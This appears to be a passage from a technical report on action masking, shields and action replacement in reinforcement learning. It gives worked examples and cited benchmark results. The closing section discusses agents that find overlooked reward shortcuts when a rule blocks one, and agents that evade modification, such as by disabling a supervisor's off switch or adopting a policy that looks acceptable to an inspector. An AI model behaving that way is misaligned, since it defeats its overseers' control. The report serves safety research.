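| hold | 0.213 | 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.792 |
| trade | 0.129 | 0.307 | 0.322 | 0.129 |
| advance | 0.078 | 0.186 | 0.271 | 0.078 |
| gamble | 0.579 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed actions. Random replacement divides gamble's probability equally among them, so advance, the action with the lowest score, becomes more than three times as likely as before. The fallback adds all of gamble's probability to the hold action. In this state, the raw policy picks gamble 58% of the time, so most of the agent's actions are substitutes under either form of replacement.

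Replacement also produces exactly the same action probabilities as masking if the program redraws from the raw policy until it gets an allowed action. This takes 1/0.421 = 2.4 draws on average in the example and requires no access to the logits. But if the raw policy picks forbidden actions 99.9% of the time, it takes 1,000 draws on average, and if the policy always returns the same forbidden action, the program never stops drawing.

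The methods differ more visibly when the action is a number. Suppose the agent draws a stake between 0 and 10 from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and the rule caps stakes at 5 when reserves are low. About 69% of draws exceed the cap. Projection changes each of these to 5, random replacement swaps each for a uniform draw between 0 and 5, and a mask samples only from the part of the distribution below 5, with its probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The average stake is 4.6 with projection, 2.9 with random replacement and 3.7 with the mask.

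Concentrating actions on the boundary has practical drawbacks. In the experiments described below, an action on the boundary often left only a small set of safe actions at the next step, so a few forbidden choices in a row could leave the agent with almost no safe actions. Small rounding errors could also make the projection fail to find any allowed action.

### Shielding before or after the choice

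*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the distinction between filtering before and after the choice. A shield is a filter that a program builds in advance from a rule and a simplified model of the environment. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

The program treats the rule and the model as a game between the agent and the environment, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game gives a look-ahead rule like the one explained earlier for the hot-water tank. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same tank as an example, and the game for it has 602 states.

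A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so it works as a hard mask. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent chooses and, if it is forbidden, substitutes an allowed one. Both rely on the same solution of the game, so they give the same guarantee.

That guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield for the water tank would allow every action. A designer who wants a cautious response in such cases has to add one separately.

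According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the main advantage of a post-posed shield is that it works with an already trained policy. The policy's code doesn't have to change. They also propose a version in which the agent ranks the actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is allowed. In the running example, ranking the actions by probability gives gamble, hold, trade, advance, and the shield would choose hold. An agent that always takes the most probable action under the mask would also choose hold.

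Recent work still uses the preemptive form. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a model of a grid world, computes the shield once before training, and trains with the masked version of PPO. In one test, the agent has to cross a slippery area without ending up in lava. There may be no policy that rules this out completely, so the designer sets a threshold for the shield.

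### A benchmark with five algorithms

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the broadest comparison of the three methods. Its benchmark has two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, and its action is two numbers.

For each task, the team computed a set of safe states by looking ahead in the same way and allowing for the worst disturbance considered. This set determined which actions all three methods allowed. The team trained agents ten times with each of five algorithms: deep Q-learning and a version of PPO with discrete actions, and PPO, TD3 and SAC with continuous actions. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

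Every agent with one of the three protections stayed safe throughout. The unprotected agents still broke the rule during training after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, where the differences were clearer, agents with random replacement earned the most reward on average over the five algorithms and needed fewer interventions than those with projection.

Results differ greatly between algorithms, which the average does not show. The table gives the average reward of trained quadrotor agents for four of the five algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

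| Algorithm | Actions | Mask | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | continuous | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| TD3 | continuous | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO | discrete | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| Deep Q-learning | discrete | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Each method came first at least once. Some algorithms also needed protection more than others. Without it, the three continuous algorithms scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of about 95%. The unprotected discrete PPO agents never broke the rule in these final tests and scored −0.11, slightly better than any protected version in the table.

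The continuous mask was also limited. It stretches or shrinks the agent's choice to fit the allowed range:

$$a' = l' + (a - l)\,\frac{u' - l'}{u - l}$$

where the full range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the allowed range from $l'$ to $u'$. When an action has several numbers, the formula applies to each one separately, so the allowed region must be a box. The benchmark also required this box to have the same centre as the full range. For stakes between 0 and 10, the centre is 5. With a cap of 5, the only allowed range with this centre is the single stake 5, so the mask would leave the agent no choice at all.

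This limit may have worsened the results for the continuous masks, but it can't explain those for discrete actions, where the mask was an ordinary one and random replacement still did better with both algorithms. One possible reason is that random substitutes make the agent explore more. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard deviation across test episodes was 0.14 for the masked discrete PPO agents and 0.16 for those with random replacement, larger than the gap between them. Both tasks are also control problems in which staying safe and doing well mostly coincide, and the benchmark has no rule like a ban on a profitable gamble. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* itself describes masking as easy to implement and effective for discrete actions.

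The other comparisons it reviews are just as mixed. In a study of adaptive cruise control, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In another driving study, the agent reached the goal less often with a discrete mask than with continuous projection, possibly because the mask offered only three actions. A fixed fallback did better than random replacement in a study of energy management, but random replacement often did better on the quadrotor.

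### A penalty for triggering the correction

The benchmark also tested a small change to the reward, which penalized the agent each time the program had to replace or project its action. The environment still carried out only the allowed action. The penalty gave the best average results for both methods. On the quadrotor task, it improved the score from −0.34 to −0.19 for discrete PPO with a fallback and from −0.39 to −0.28 for continuous PPO with random replacement, but the score for TD3 with random replacement fell from −0.19 to −0.21.

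Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why such a penalty can help. With a cap of 5, projection turns stakes of 6 and 9 into the same stake, which earns the same reward. The agent therefore can't learn from the reward that 6 is closer to the allowed range, and it has no reason to move towards that range. They call this effect action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction:

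$$h = w\,(a - a')^2$$

With $w = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for a stake of 6 and 1.6 for a stake of 9, so the agent learns which direction to move.

Projection can be part of the environment, where the learning algorithm receives only its effects, or part of the policy, where the algorithm also calculates how the corrected action depends on the original one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for some algorithms with random policies, but the results can differ for policies that always return the same action in a given state. Aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, because a small change to a forbidden stake doesn't change the corrected stake, which makes the calculated gradient zero. With suitable remedies, making the projection part of the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments.

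A mask needs no such penalty because the agent never chooses a forbidden action. This report later discusses how an agent adapts when a program alters its actions.

### Masks for continuous actions

A policy over continuous actions, such as the size of a stake, has no logits to mask, because the network can't produce a score for each of infinitely many values. It usually produces the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution instead, and changing either affects every stake at once. A continuous mask therefore has to change the distribution or the action drawn from it.

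*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways to do this for convex allowed regions, where a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside the region. Unlike the mask in the benchmark, these methods don't require a box with a common centre.

The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre $c$ of the allowed region:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}}{\lambda_{\text{full}}}\,(a - c)$$

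Here $\lambda_{\text{allowed}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{full}}$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the allowed region and to the edge of the full range. With the cap at 5, the centre is 2.5. Above the centre, the allowed region extends 2.5 units and the full range 7.5, so the ray mask divides the distance from the centre by three. A stake of 10 becomes 5 and a stake of 6 becomes 3.67. A stake of 4 becomes 3, although the rule permits 4. The mask would therefore change even permitted choices of a policy that trained without it. An agent that trains with the ray mask can learn to compensate for it, and the policy gradient has the same form as without the mask.

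The generator mask changes what the network chooses. It describes the allowed region as a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The network picks the coefficients, and the program calculates

$$a' = c + Gz$$

where $z$ is the list of coefficients and the columns of $G$ are the directions. With the cap at 5, $c$ and $G$ are both 2.5, so coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 give stakes of 0, 2.5 and 5. For an action made of two numbers, three directions can describe a hexagon, which allows the limit on one number to depend on the other.

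The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of a hard mask on logits. It sets the probability density outside the allowed region to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{A(s)} \pi(b \mid s)\, db} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s)$$

The integral is the probability that the raw policy picks an allowed action. It corresponds to the sum over allowed actions in the discrete case, but for most regions it has no simple formula. Stolz and colleagues therefore treated it as a constant when they computed the gradient. This is the naive masking error described earlier for discrete actions.

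The error can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the agent in the stake example draws a stake of 4 and the result is good. Under the raw policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(4 - 6)/2^2 = -0.5$, so the update lowers the mean. Under the masked policy, the average stake allowed by the cap, 3.74, replaces the 6. The gradient is then $(4 - 3.74)/2^2 = 0.07$, so the correct update raises the mean slightly.

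In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) estimate the missing term. When the allowed region is a box and the policy draws each number independently from a normal distribution, they calculate the integral exactly. For other convex regions, they interpolate between the values for a box inside the region and a box around it. Their method also covers regions in several pieces, such as stakes below 2 or between 4 and 5. The program draws actions from the raw policy until one is allowed, and switches to a slower method after a fixed number of failures. The more accurate estimates significantly improved performance on three benchmark tasks.

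### Results on four continuous tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested their 2024 masks with PPO on four tasks, training ten agents per setting. In the first task, an agent steers around an obstacle to a goal. In the second and third, it stabilises a quadrotor in two and three dimensions, respectively. In the fourth, a two-legged robot learns to walk under a cap on the total power of its joints. The table gives the average return after training and the approximate share of the action space that the rule allows.

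| Task | Allowed share | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

The masks did clearly better than random replacement on the goal-reaching and walking tasks, and about as well on both quadrotor tasks. In this version of the 2D quadrotor task, the program often could not find a suitable box of allowed actions. The box requirement may therefore partly explain why the continuous masks did poorly in the earlier benchmark, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

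From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues infer that masking beats replacement when the allowed share is not too small. The walking robot is an exception, with the smallest allowed share and one of the largest gaps between masking and replacement. A likely explanation is that most of its early choices exceeded the power cap, so random substitutes determined most of its movements and it learned little about its own choices.

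The unmasked robot's return of 1 is weak evidence about masking, because the episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded the cap. Imposing the cap with the ray mask made the robot perform only slightly worse than one with no cap, which almost always used more power than the cap allowed.

Masking and replacement both slowed training on the walking task. Compared with training without a mask, the generator mask took about 1.6 times as long, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the team left it out.

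### Choosing a method

For discrete actions, masking requires checking every action at every step, while replacement requires checking only the agent's choice and having one safe substitute. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason replacement and projection often need less computation. The difference is negligible for a rule that compares reserves with a threshold, but substantial when each check involves predicting traffic, as in the lane-changing system.

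| Actions | Cost of checking | Access to the policy | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | low for every action | logits or probabilities | hard mask |
| Discrete | low for every action | a ranking of actions | highest-ranked allowed action |
| Discrete | low for each draw | random draws only | redraw until allowed, then a fallback after a set number of tries |
| Discrete | high | the chosen action only | replacement with a fallback |
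| Continuous, allowed region is a box | low | mean and standard deviation | distributional mask with the exact integral |
| Continuous, other convex region | moderate | the network's outputs, before training | generator mask |
| Continuous, other convex region | moderate | the chosen action, from the start of training | ray mask |
| Continuous, policy already trained | moderate | the chosen action only | projection if the nearest allowed action is easy to find, otherwise a fallback |

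## Using the mask in training, in deployment or in both

A designer can apply the mask during training, during deployment (when the finished policy does its real work) or during both.

| Mask in training | Mask in deployment | When the agent can break the rule | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | never | the masked policy, which will also act in deployment |
| no | yes | in training | the raw policy, which may rely on forbidden actions |
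| yes | no | in deployment | the masked policy, although the raw policy will act in deployment |
| no | no | in both | the raw policy |

A two-turn version of the strategy game shows why the choice matters. A player who holds on the first turn, when reserves are ample, finishes the game with a return of 4. A player who advances instead earns nothing on that turn and starts the second with low reserves. Gambling then returns 6 on average and holding returns 1, but the rule forbids gambling when reserves are low.

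An agent that trains without the mask learns to advance and then gamble, for a return of 6. If the mask is added only in deployment, the agent still advances, because its first-turn logits reflect that return of 6, but it then has to hold and gets 1. An agent that trains with the mask learns that advancing leads to a return of 1, so it holds on the first turn and gets 4. The rule therefore lowers the return by 2, and adding it only after training lowers the return by another 3.

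### The mask in both

The mask is usually applied in both training and deployment. The policy then trains under the same restriction it will face later, and the agent never takes a forbidden action. This should be the default if the program can evaluate the rule in deployment.

The masks used in training and deployment must also match. Suppose the threshold for low reserves was 20 in training. If the designer raises it to 30 in deployment, an agent with reserves between 20 and 29 faces a restriction it was not trained with. If the designer lowers it to 10, an agent with reserves between 10 and 19 is allowed to gamble but has no experience of gambling at those levels. A designer who expects to adjust the threshold could vary it during training and include it in the network's input.

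Even with the same rule, a masked policy may cope badly when conditions change. Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, trained agents to assign computing tasks from vehicles to roadside servers. One agent had a mask that removed servers without enough free capacity, and the other received a penalty for choosing them. The masked agent levelled off at a reward of about 280 after 500,000 steps. The penalised agent reached 240 to 250 after 900,000 steps and still made an invalid choice about 3% of the time. (Its reward includes the penalties for those choices, so the gap overstates the difference in the quality of its valid choices.)

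The team then tested both agents with more servers or more vehicles than in training. When seven or more servers shared the same total capacity, each had less room, and the masked agent's share of accepted tasks fell sharply below the penalised agent's. Heavy traffic had a similar effect. A mask keeps an agent from choosing a full server but doesn't stop it from filling the servers in an order that leaves no room for later requests.

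Sayegh and colleagues attribute the difference to what each policy learned to rely on. By their estimate, inputs that determine whether a choice is valid, such as free capacity, accounted for 52% of the total influence on the masked agent's decisions and 60% on the penalised agent's. This gap is modest and comes from a single simulated task.

### The mask only in deployment

An agent trained without the mask plans around moves it can no longer make, and it may also choose poorly among the moves that remain. If it gambled 99% of the time when reserves were low, it rarely tried holding, trading or advancing there. Training barely changes the logits of actions this rare, so once the mask removes gambling, the agent has to choose among the other three using logits whose order may be little better than it was at the start of training.

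The agent may also reach states it rarely saw in training. When its reserves are low, the unmasked agent gambles and soon either recovers or is ruined. The mask blocks the gamble, so the agent may stay low on reserves for many turns.

Masking only in deployment does little harm if the agent rarely used the forbidden action or if its earlier moves did not depend on it. It is also the quickest way to impose a rule that the designer thinks of after training. Further training with the mask can then adapt the policy, but progress may be slow. In the two-turn game, an agent that advances 99.9% of the time tries holding in only one game in a thousand. The football agent that trained for a month without a mask and then for 48 hours with one ended slightly weaker than the agent that never had a mask.

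### The mask only in training

When the mask comes off, nothing enforces the rule. Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS by evaluating their masked agents without the mask.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Invalid units selected per episode without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 |

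An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the two largest maps the agents wasted at least three quarters of their steps. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents still behave usefully to some extent, and much better than agents trained with penalties. That is true on the three larger maps, but on the smallest, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 did better than agents whose mask had been removed.

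A later study by Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger drop. It used the same game and maps but trained agents for a million steps, twice as long. Once the mask was removed, the agents earned a little reward on the smallest map and none on the other three. Each study used only four runs per setting. The disagreement suggests that an agent's behaviour after its mask is removed depends on details that training does not control.

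If the mask in μRTS had enforced a designer's rule, each of the 151 invalid selections per episode on the largest map would have broken that rule.

Tests with risky actions are closer to that situation. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shield blocked actions that were too likely to end badly. Every 10,000 training steps, the current policy played 1,000 games with the shield off. In these games, policies trained without a shield scored clearly higher and had fewer safety violations than policies trained with one, probably because they had experienced the results of risky moves and learned to avoid them.

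*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns against removing a shield suddenly, because the agent relies on it too heavily. It proposes fading the shield out by applying it at each step with a probability that falls over time. The agent then sometimes takes an action the shield would have blocked, receives a negative reward and learns to avoid it.

Fading works only if the forbidden action leads to a lower return. In the two-turn game, an agent with a fading mask would learn to gamble because gambling gives a higher return. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain, which brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's size.

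### What a masked action's logit means

If a policy is trained with the mask, the agent never takes a forbidden action in the states where the mask rules it out. The action's logit in those states reflects only the network's initial values and whatever has carried over from other states, so a high logit is not evidence that the agent learned to prefer the action and that only the mask prevents it.

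This carry-over can be large. Suppose all four logits in the running example start equal, and training raises gamble's logit by 3 in states with ample reserves. If 80% of the change carries over to states with low reserves, gamble's logit rises by 2.4 there. With the other logits unchanged, gamble's raw probability rises from 0.25 to 0.79, even though the agent has never gambled with low reserves.

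Zabounidis and colleagues observed this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent descends staircases. A network trained with a mask gave "descend" a raw probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where the agent was not on a staircase. Descending does nothing in those states, so the high probability can't reflect any benefit from it. The network had learned to descend at staircases but not to distinguish those states from the others.

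A low logit for a masked action doesn't show that the agent has learned to avoid that action, and later training in other states may raise the logit.

The raw probability shows how often the agent would break the rule if the mask failed. In the running example, it would gamble 58% of the time in that state. If the policy trained without the mask, the logit also reflects the agent's experience of gambling there, so a high logit probably means that gambling led to high reward.

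### Naive masking

In naive masking, the agent draws its actions from the masked policy, but the program computes the update from the raw policy. In PPO, the program can do this by leaving the mask out of both probabilities in the ratio that limits each update, or out of only the new policy's probability.

If the program applies the mask to the old probability but not the new one, the ratio for hold in the running example starts at 0.213/0.506 = 0.42 instead of 1. Every allowed action starts at the same ratio, because 0.42 is the total raw probability of the allowed actions. When only 2 of 576 choices are valid and all logits are equal, the ratio starts at 0.0035.

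Because of this mismatch, PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio no longer keep changes to the policy small. PPO does not learn from a bad outcome if the ratio is already below 0.8, or from a good outcome if it is already above 1.2. Here the ratio starts at 0.42, so a bad outcome after holding has no effect. Good outcomes can keep raising the raw probability of hold until it reaches 1.2 × 0.506 = 0.607, almost three times its starting value. If the program had stored the raw probability, the limit would have been 1.2 × 0.213 = 0.256.

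When both probabilities are raw, the ratio starts at 1 and the error is harder to notice. Write $Z(s)$ for the total raw probability of the allowed set. Then

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi'(a \mid s) + \log Z(s)$$

so the naive update is the correct masked update plus the advantage times the gradient of $\log Z(s)$. After a good outcome, the extra term shifts probability from forbidden to allowed actions. After a bad one, it does the reverse. If the agent holds, the advantage is −1 and the step size is 0.1, gamble's logit rises from 2.0 to 2.058, although the agent did not gamble.

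Hou and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and conclude that the naive gradient is valid, and that it both improves the masked policy and lowers the probability of invalid actions. But the term that lowers this probability is weighted by the advantage divided by $Z(s)$. After a bad outcome the weight is negative, and the term pushes the probability up instead. If the advantages are accurate, they average to zero over the masked policy's choices in each state, so this term cancels on average in the first update from a batch.

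The extra term can still lower the forbidden probabilities on later passes through the same batch. By then the policy has shifted towards the better allowed actions, so the average is positive. In a game where returns are mostly negative, a simpler algorithm that uses returns instead of advantages would tend to make forbidden actions more probable.

In μRTS, naive masking learned slowly on large maps but reached high returns. The table compares it with correct masking. Time to solve is the share of training completed before the average return exceeded 40.

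| Map | Time to solve, correct masking | Time to solve, naive masking | Final return, naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 9% | 12% | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 11% | 14% | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 11% | 31% | 40.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 18% | 49% | 38.5 |

On the smallest map, the naively masked agent even learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. But Huang and Ontañón found that its policy changed far more between updates than with any other method, and they expect this to hurt performance on harder tasks. They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If their program compared old masked probabilities with new raw ones, part of the measured change would appear even without any learning. In the running example, comparing masked with raw probabilities gives a divergence of 0.87 by itself.

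In Hou and colleagues' experiments, correct masking was again the fastest, solving each map within about 3% to 7% of training. However, its average return fluctuated and was only about 34, while both forms of naive masking reached almost 40. The results therefore don't show that naive masking always leads to a worse final policy.

The larger difference appeared when the mask was removed. Agents trained with raw probabilities in both places kept a return of about 30, and those trained with the mismatched ratio did best. Hou and colleagues use this ratio deliberately as a form of importance sampling, a technique for training one policy on actions drawn from another. PPO's limits on the ratio probably help here. Bad outcomes have no effect while the ratio is below 0.8, so good outcomes dominate and push raw probability towards the allowed actions.

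Importance sampling normally requires that every action the trained policy might take has some chance of appearing in the data. Forbidden actions never appear, so the method can't estimate their value and in effect treats them as average. This could be an advantage for a designer's rule, because the agent would learn to prefer good allowed actions to gambling without finding out that gambling pays. But softmax would still give gambling some probability, so without a mask this method doesn't guarantee that the agent will never gamble.

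### Training the network to predict the mask

Some rules depend on information that is available only in training. For example, a simulator may report exactly which actions are safe, but a physical robot can't measure this. Zabounidis and colleagues propose feasibility classification, in which the network learns to predict the mask and the program uses the prediction in deployment.

1. The designer adds one output per action to the network. It estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state.
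2. During training, the true mask restricts the agent as usual.
3. The program compares the estimates with the true mask and adds the prediction error to the PPO loss, which is the quantity that training minimises.
4. In deployment, the program masks every action whose estimate is 0.5 or lower.

The predictor shares its early layers with the policy, so the prediction error also trains those layers to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't.

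Not all prediction errors matter equally. Wrongly masking an action that the policy would almost never take changes little, but wrongly masking its favourite action changes a lot. The program therefore weights each error by how much it would alter the policy:

$$w_a = \pi(a \mid s)\,\left|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\right|$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ are the policies under the true and predicted masks. If either probability were zero, the weight could be infinite, so in this calculation the program sets the logits of masked actions to −20 instead of negative infinity.

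The table gives the average return in Craftax for three types of network.

| Network | No mask in training | Mask only, true mask in the test | Mask and predictor, true mask in the test | Mask and predictor, predicted mask in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Replacing the true mask with predictions at deployment lowered the score of the agent with the predictor from 48.8 to 43.2, or about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare the 43.2 with 43.9, the score of a different agent that trained without any mask. With a standard loss that weights all actions equally, the hybrid network's return fell much further, from 45.0 to 21.2, when it switched to predicted masks.

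Agents trained with a mask but no predictor scored −0.9 in the same test. The paper treats this as evidence that such agents' performance collapses when the mask is removed. But they had no trained predictor to supply the masks, so the score does not show how their raw policies would perform without any mask.

The predictor was 99% accurate, but that would be less reassuring if it were enforcing a designer's rule. If it wrongly allowed gambling in 1% of states with low reserves, and the policy gambled 58% of the time when allowed, the agent would break the rule about 58 times in 10,000 such decisions. Overall accuracy can also be misleading when a rule seldom applies. If reserves are low in 2% of states and the rule forbids one action in four, a predictor that allows everything is 99.5% accurate. The designer should measure errors separately in the states where the rule forbids something.

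Engineers can inspect an explicit predictor's output and correct particular errors. But when the program can read the reserves directly, the true mask is simpler and more reliable.

### Adding the rule to the loss

The network can also learn the rule without a separate predictor. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* calls ordinary masking "gradient-free", because a masked logit gets no gradient, and proposes a gradient-based alternative. It adds a term to the loss that grows with the raw probability of the invalid actions:

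$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For a single forbidden action with raw probability $p$, the derivative with respect to its logit is $\lambda p(1-p)$. In the running example, this is 0.579 × 0.421 = 0.244 for gamble when $\lambda$ is 1, so each update lowers gamble's logit. The program must compute the term from the raw policy, because the masked probability of a forbidden action is always zero and has no gradient.

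Unlike a penalty in the reward, this term works even if the agent never breaks the rule. The mask can stay on throughout training while the term lowers the raw probability of gambling in every low-reserve state the agent visits. The term doesn't have to outweigh the reward from gambling in those states, because the agent never receives that reward. It only has to counteract the tendency to gamble that carries over from states where gambling is allowed.

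Carry-over also works in the other direction, so a large $\lambda$ can discourage gambling when reserves are ample, at least until experience in those states corrects it. The effect weakens as the raw probability falls. At 0.001, the derivative is only about 0.001, and the probability never reaches zero.

The study distinguishes rules worth learning from rules that aren't. In a job shop, each job must pass through several machines in a fixed order, and a network can benefit from learning this constraint because it is permanent. A machine breakdown is a random outside event, and according to the study, teaching the network to anticipate the mask that represents it has no benefit. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on gambling with low reserves suits the added loss, while a ban that the designer may lift next week is better left to the mask.

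There is little evidence yet on how well the added loss works. In the study's ablation, agents with masking trained more steadily and reached a higher final reward than agents without it. The ablation did not test the gradient-based version with the mask switched off, which would show whether the network had learned the rule.

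## How a policy adapts to the rules it is trained under

A mask removes an action but leaves the reward unchanged. If the forbidden action was rewarded for its result, any allowed route to that result still earns the same reward. The agent needs no information about the rule to find such a route. It tries the allowed actions, and training makes the ones that happen to produce the result more probable.

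Sometimes the best remaining behavior is the one the designer wanted. Once the rule for the boat excluded moving back and forth over one checkpoint, the agent could gain net reward only by sailing laps. In other cases, the agent finds a substitute that the designer didn't think of but would also have forbidden.

### A choice between two rooms

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor and enters one of two rooms. Each room has an ordinary task and a shortcut that lets the agent earn reward without doing the task. The designer has masked the shortcut in room 1 but overlooked the one in room 2.

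| Room | Ordinary task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 (forbidden) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 (overlooked) |

Without a mask, the best choice is the shortcut in room 1. With the mask, room 1 is worth 2 and room 2 is worth 2.5. A Q-learning agent whose update target excludes masked actions therefore goes to room 2 and takes the shortcut there. The rule lowers the agent's return by 0.5, but the agent still doesn't do the ordinary task the designer wanted.

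If the update target instead ignores the mask and the agent correctly estimates the value of the forbidden shortcut as 3, Room 1 appears to be worth 3. The agent goes there, finds the shortcut blocked and does the ordinary task for a reward of 2. It earns less than the other agent but does what the designer wanted.

An unmasked target is normally a mistake, as explained earlier, and it helps here only because of the numbers in this example. If the shortcut in room 2 gave a reward of 3.5, both agents would take it. In the two-turn game of the previous section, ignoring the rule cut the agent's return from 4 to 1. Whether a designer should want the agent to plan around a rule depends on the agent's other options.

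The agent may also take a long time to find the loophole. If it chooses at random in room 2, it earns 1.75 on average, less than the 2 it earns in room 1. A policy-gradient algorithm will therefore favour room 1 at first. Room 2 becomes the better choice only when the agent takes the shortcut there more than two thirds of the time, and an agent that soon settles on room 1 may visit room 2 too rarely to learn this.

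### A model of altered actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study learning when the executed action can differ from the one the policy specifies. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the usual description of states, actions, transitions and rewards:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary problem, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. The model also covers damaged motors and random noise. Because the probability can depend on the whole policy, the model can even represent a supervisor who inspects the network before letting the agent proceed.

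Langlois and Everitt represent a constraint by setting $P_A$ to the form of the masked policy that divides each allowed action's probability by the total probability of the allowed actions. This fails if the policy puts all its probability on forbidden actions, because the total is then zero. A softmax policy with finite logits never does this, but a Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-valued action can. Masked Q-learning avoids the problem by taking the highest-valued allowed action.

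Langlois and Everitt then ask which policy each learning objective leads to. In an ordinary problem, the objectives they consider all lead to an optimal policy, but the objectives can lead to different policies when something alters the agent's actions.

- **Reward maximisation** judges a policy only by the return it actually obtains. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and move towards the more successful ones, work this way. They take full account of alterations.
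- **Bellman optimality** is the objective of ordinary Q-learning. Its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, considers every action in the next state and doesn't contain $P_A$. The solution is the best policy for an environment without alterations.
- **Policy value** is the objective of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target is $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$ for a single next action $a'$. Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy and so ignores alterations. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed, so it takes account of alterations at later steps but not at the current one. Its equations do not always have a solution.

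An agent can avoid having its actions altered in two ways. It can move towards states where alterations restrict it less, or it can choose a policy that doesn't trigger them in the current state, such as one that looks acceptable to a supervisor who inspects it. Reward maximisation can favour both, but Empirical Sarsa can favour only the first. If a mask depends only on the state, changing the policy in that state can't change the mask, so the agent can get around the rule only by moving towards less restricted states, as it does when it chooses room 2.

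In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) redraw the diagram from the 2021 paper, which could suggest that the agent observes each alteration before it acts. In their version, each decision depends only on the state, while the alterations influence which policy the agent adopts. They also point out that the training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but a finished policy generally does not. A policy therefore can't learn a substitute in response to a new rule while it is frozen, but it can once training resumes.

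### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions on two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for safety problems. In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal through a passage where a supervisor may stop it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the supervisor's off-switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of the agent's choices.

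The last two columns of the table give the results. The room column shows what the theory predicts for the two-room example if every estimate is correct.

| Algorithm | Room chosen | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | no | yes |
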